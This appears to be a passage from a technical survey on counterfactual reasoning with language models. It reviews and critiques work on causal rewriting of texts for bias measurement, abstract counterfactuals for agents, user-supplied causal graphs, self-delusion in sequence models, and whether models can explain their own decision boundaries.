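In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) made the rule for rewriting explicit by inventing a causal model of the people described. They created three sets of texts: interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work; personal statements from job applicants; and forum posts by people with symptoms of a disease. Equations generate each person's characteristics, and GPT-4o writes the text from those characteristics, a template and some personal details.

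To change a nurse's gender, they keep the noise in the equations and recalculate everything downstream. The equation for the nurse's department, for instance, is

$$D = \mathrm{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon_D)$$

with the result limited to the range 0 to 3. $G$ is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and $R$ is a number that stands for race. If $R$ and the noise $\varepsilon_D$ are both 0, a woman works in family practice ($D=0$) and a man in intensive care ($D=1$). The change of gender therefore moves this nurse to another department, and GPT-4o writes a new interview to match. It writes at temperature zero, because otherwise its sampling noise could also change the text.

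They then measured how much each change affected a model's predictions. The score is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2. The table gives averages for three of the five models and, for comparison, the effect built into the equations.

| | Race, nurses | Gender, nurses | Race, applicants | Gender, applicants | Weakness, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
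| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, trained on these texts | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not trained on them | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o, not trained on them | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Effect in the equations | 0.48 | 1.27 | 0.64 | 0.37 | – |

Toker and colleagues conclude that commercial models respond much less to demographic characteristics, probably because developers trained them not to discriminate. Their results support this only weakly. For the nurses, GPT-4o responded to race more than any other model. It also responded less than the trained models to general weakness, a symptom no developer would want it to ignore. A simpler explanation is that Qwen had learned the invented equations from examples and GPT-4o had not.

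The scores also don't isolate gender. In the equations for job applicants, gender affects an applicant's quality only through things like education and work experience, which change when gender is changed, so a model that ignored gender could still get a positive score. Some changes may not have appeared in the text, since human readers could find only 85 per cent of the intended characteristics in the applicants' statements.

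Another experiment compared four sets of instructions for rewriting. Gemini 1.5 Pro edited the applicants' statements under each set, and the researchers measured how far the estimated effects were from those given by the causal model.

| Instruction to Gemini | Average error |
|---|---|
| Change the concept | 0.59 |
| Change it and keep all other concepts fixed | 0.54 |
| Change it and keep its causes fixed | 0.55 |
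| Change it, keep its causes fixed and let its effects vary | 0.57 |

The last instruction is closest to how the causal model works. Toker and colleagues call it the best, but in their own results, keeping everything else fixed did slightly better. Gemini had to guess how a change of gender would affect education in an invented world, and it may have guessed badly.

### When a token means something else

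The choice of concept also matters when we describe what a model *did*. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona and colleagues imagine an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. What would it have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and options 1 and 3 are cautious?

Keeping the sampling noise fixed favours the token "2", even if its meaning has changed. Suppose the model gives options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in both scenes. If it wrote "2" in the first scene, where that meant hiding from the bear, the same Gumbel noise would make it write "2" in the second, where that means facing the lion.

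Pona and colleagues instead carry over an abstract description of the action, $Y$, such as "cautious" or "courageous". Their method has three steps:

1. From the original scene and the observed description, infer the noise behind the description.
2. Use that noise to find the probability of each description $y'$ in the new scene $s'$.
3. Choose an action that fits the description.

The probability of an action $a'$ in the new scene is then

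$$P_{\text{cf}}(a' \mid s') = \sum_{y'} P_{\text{cf}}(y' \mid s')\,\frac{P(y' \mid s', a')\,P(a' \mid s')}{P(y' \mid s')}$$

The fraction is the ordinary probability of the action given its description. We can estimate it by running the model many times, without access to its code.

In the example, suppose option 1 in the woods is to face the bear and option 3 is to run away. The probability of caution is then 0.8 with the bear and 0.5 with the lion. If we use the Gumbel-max model for the description, an agent that was cautious stays cautious with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The last column divides this probability between the two cautious options in proportion to their usual probabilities.

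| Option in the lion scene | Fresh run | Same noise for the token | Same noise for the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cautious | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2, face the lion | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 3, cautious | 0.3 | 0 | 0.375 |

The paper's equations put the noise in the step from the action to its description, which differs slightly from our calculation. In its adventure games, the scene and the action determine the description, so this noise has no effect. If we took the equations literally, we would learn nothing from the first step, and the method would reduce to a fresh run. But the published examples do shift towards the observed kind of action, so the noise presumably belongs to the description as a whole, as in our calculation. We then need a mechanism for choosing descriptions, and with three or more descriptions, the output probabilities don't determine its counterfactuals, just as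 they didn't for tokens.

The method also breaks consistency for actions. If we suppose that the agent met the bear, which is what actually happened, the method implies that the agent would certainly have been cautious, but would have hidden with probability only 0.5/0.8 and run away otherwise. Pona and colleagues acknowledge that they infer what happens in a group of similar actions instead of tracking the individual action.

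A test of the method used 250 short biographies, GPT-2 XL, and the gender steering that Ravfogel and colleagues had tried. The abstract description was the person's profession. The most probable profession changed in 40 per cent of cases with token-level noise and in 4 per cent with the abstract method. In one case with token-level noise, a journalist became someone with a law degree, whom the classifier labelled an attorney.

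The method also did better than token-level noise with emotions in Reddit comments. When the last token of the prompt was changed, the most probable emotion changed in 2 per cent of GPT-2 XL's continuations with the method and 32 per cent with token-level noise. When GPT-4o mini chose the categories, the figures were 27 and 54 per cent.

These results show that the method preserves the chosen description, as designed, but not that a journalist *would* have stayed a journalist. If we hold the profession fixed, we can't find out whether gender steering changes people's professions as a side effect.

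The result also depends on how we sort the agent's actions into categories. If we sorted them by whether the agent stays where it is, hiding from the bear would be in the same category as facing the lion, and the method would make facing the lion more likely. If we put all actions in a single category, the method would give the same probabilities as a fresh run. Pona and colleagues say the categories should be neither too coarse nor too fine, and leave the choice to an expert or another language model.

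### A graph supplied by the user

In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (Bynum and Cho, 2024), the user decides in advance which concepts exist and which sentences express them, and draws the causal graph. The language model supplies only the probabilities. Bynum and Cho call the result a sequence-driven structural causal model.

One of their examples has five variables: a person's name, a friend's name, the weather, whether the person goes to the gym or runs outside, and whether their marathon time improves. Each variable has a short list of possible sentences. To choose between the gym and a run, the program gives the language model only the sentences for that variable's parents, such as "My name is Charlie. The weather outside is cold." It then compares the probabilities of the permitted continuations. If $pa$ is the parents' text and $\Omega$ the list of permitted sentences,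 the probability of sentence $v$ is

$$P(v \mid pa) = \frac{P_{\text{LM}}(pa \circ v)}{\sum_{v' \in \Omega} P_{\text{LM}}(pa \circ v')}$$

where $\circ$ again means "followed by". The program removes an arrow from the graph by withholding text. Charlie's name cannot directly affect the marathon time because the model doesn't receive the name when it chooses that sentence. The graph may even be absurd. In one version, going to the gym affects the weather, and data generated with GPT-2 still showed the correlations that this graph implies.

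To compute a counterfactual, the program keeps the recorded values of the exogenous variables (here the two names) and of everything else that is not downstream of the change, then resamples everything downstream. Bynum and Cho use Pearl's terms, but their exogenous variables do not include the sampler's noise, so their procedure is closer to Barbero's semantics than to the Gumbel methods. The marathon time could therefore change even if we set the choice of exercise to the value it already had.

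This avoids the problem of many wordings by fixing one sentence for each value. It suits Bynum and Cho's main purpose, which is to generate artificial data with known effects for testing statistical methods. It tells us less about what the same language model would do with an ordinary prompt, which it receives all at once.

### Text as evidence

Changing a prompt intervenes on the model's input, but the model learned from text that people wrote for their own reasons. In medical records, a sentence about morphine usually means that the patient was in severe pain. If we add "The doctor gave her morphine" to a story, the model may therefore predict more pain, even though morphine relieves it. The changed prediction correctly shows how the added sentence affects the model's output, but it is a poor guide to the effect of morphine.

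*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead a model about its own actions. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it, and a model learns to predict records of the expert's choices. We then let the model choose a box without giving it the prize's location.

Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box opened and $o$ what is inside. In the records, the expert's choice reveals where the prize is, so the model's prediction is

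$$P(o = \text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(o = \text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1$$

The model opens a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty. But its own choice carries no information about $\theta$, so the correct calculation uses the original probabilities of one half:

$$P(o = \text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(o = \text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}$$

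Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. They give the example of a fast-food chatbot that happens to write that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own sentence as evidence that they are. They solve this by treating what the model writes as an intervention and what it receives from outside as an observation.

This is consistent with the earlier result that forcing the first token of a reply and conditioning on it give the same distribution. That result concerns the graph of the program, where nothing hidden affects both the first token and the later ones. Here, $do(a)$ is an intervention in the graph of the world that produced the training text, where the expert's knowledge affected both the choice and the report of what was in the box. The network can make the mistake because it computes the same distribution from the same tokens, whoever chose them.

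The two calculations agree if the prompt reveals where the prize is. Chat models also receive special tokens that mark who wrote each part of the text, so training could teach them to treat their own words differently. Ortega and colleagues show that a suitable training signal can do this, but its designer has to know which parts of the text are actions.

### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

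If a bank's model rejects a loan application, a counterfactual explanation might be that it would have approved the same application with a higher income. Researchers usually search for such changes with a program, but if the model is a language model, they can also ask it.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven models with up to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Each model answered a question, rewrote the question so that the model's answer would change to a given target, and then answered the rewritten question in a fresh conversation. The rewritten question counted as a valid explanation if this last answer matched the target.

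In one case, Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When asked to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, it raised the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but Llama got 26 when it solved the problem.

At temperature zero, 0 to 13 per cent of the explanations were valid for maths problems, 33 to 90 per cent for decisions such as whether to grant a loan, and 42 to 99 per cent for the sentiment of film reviews. The low maths scores probably reflect limits in arithmetic as much as in self-knowledge, because the model had to construct a problem with a particular solution.

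Validity alone is also too easy a test. A model could explain why it valued a house at less than $1.5 million by describing a mansion, which it would value at more. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) therefore checked whether models could find the smallest change that would alter their answer. They used simple descriptions, such as a person's age and education, and ran each model on every possible combination of these details, so they knew where its answers changed.

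When asked for any change that would alter the answer, OpenAI's o3 always gave a valid one. But in 46 per cent of the cases where it had to make a house more expensive, it chose the largest values allowed: four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to alter the answer. In predictions of income, the average share of valid changes across seven models fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The models found the exact smallest change in about 3 per cent of cases without that instruction and 15 per cent with it. The newest models in either study date from the first half of 2025, so current ones may do better.

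Beckers notes that the method of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues is sound only for deterministic models. At higher temperatures, a model might predict that it will answer "25" and then do so in 60 per cent of fresh runs, so a single run would often make a good prediction look wrong. Beckers suggests estimating the simple semantics from many fresh runs and comparing the model's predictions with that estimate.

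### Which counterfactual to use

The right method depends on whether the question concerns a model's general behaviour, one particular run or the world that the text describes.

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Can the model predict its own answers to changed prompts? | Fresh runs in a new conversation |
| Which small change of prompt would have led to a very different reply? | Fresh runs, compared with repeated runs on the original prompt |
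| Does an applicant's gender affect decisions on average? | Fresh runs on both versions, with a stated rule for rewriting |
| Would this applicant have got an interview on that occasion? | Replay of the stored noise |
| How would an agent with the same attitude have acted elsewhere? | Abstract counterfactuals, with a stated description |
| Does a statistical method recover a known effect? | Artificial data from a graph that the user supplies |
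| Would the patient have recovered with another drug? | A causal model of the patient |

Beckers proposes one more use, which requires nothing from the original run. Suppose a user asks "Is the King of France bald?" and no reply has a high probability. The program could try similar prompts and, if one about the *President* of France has a reply with a high probability, ask whether the user meant the President.
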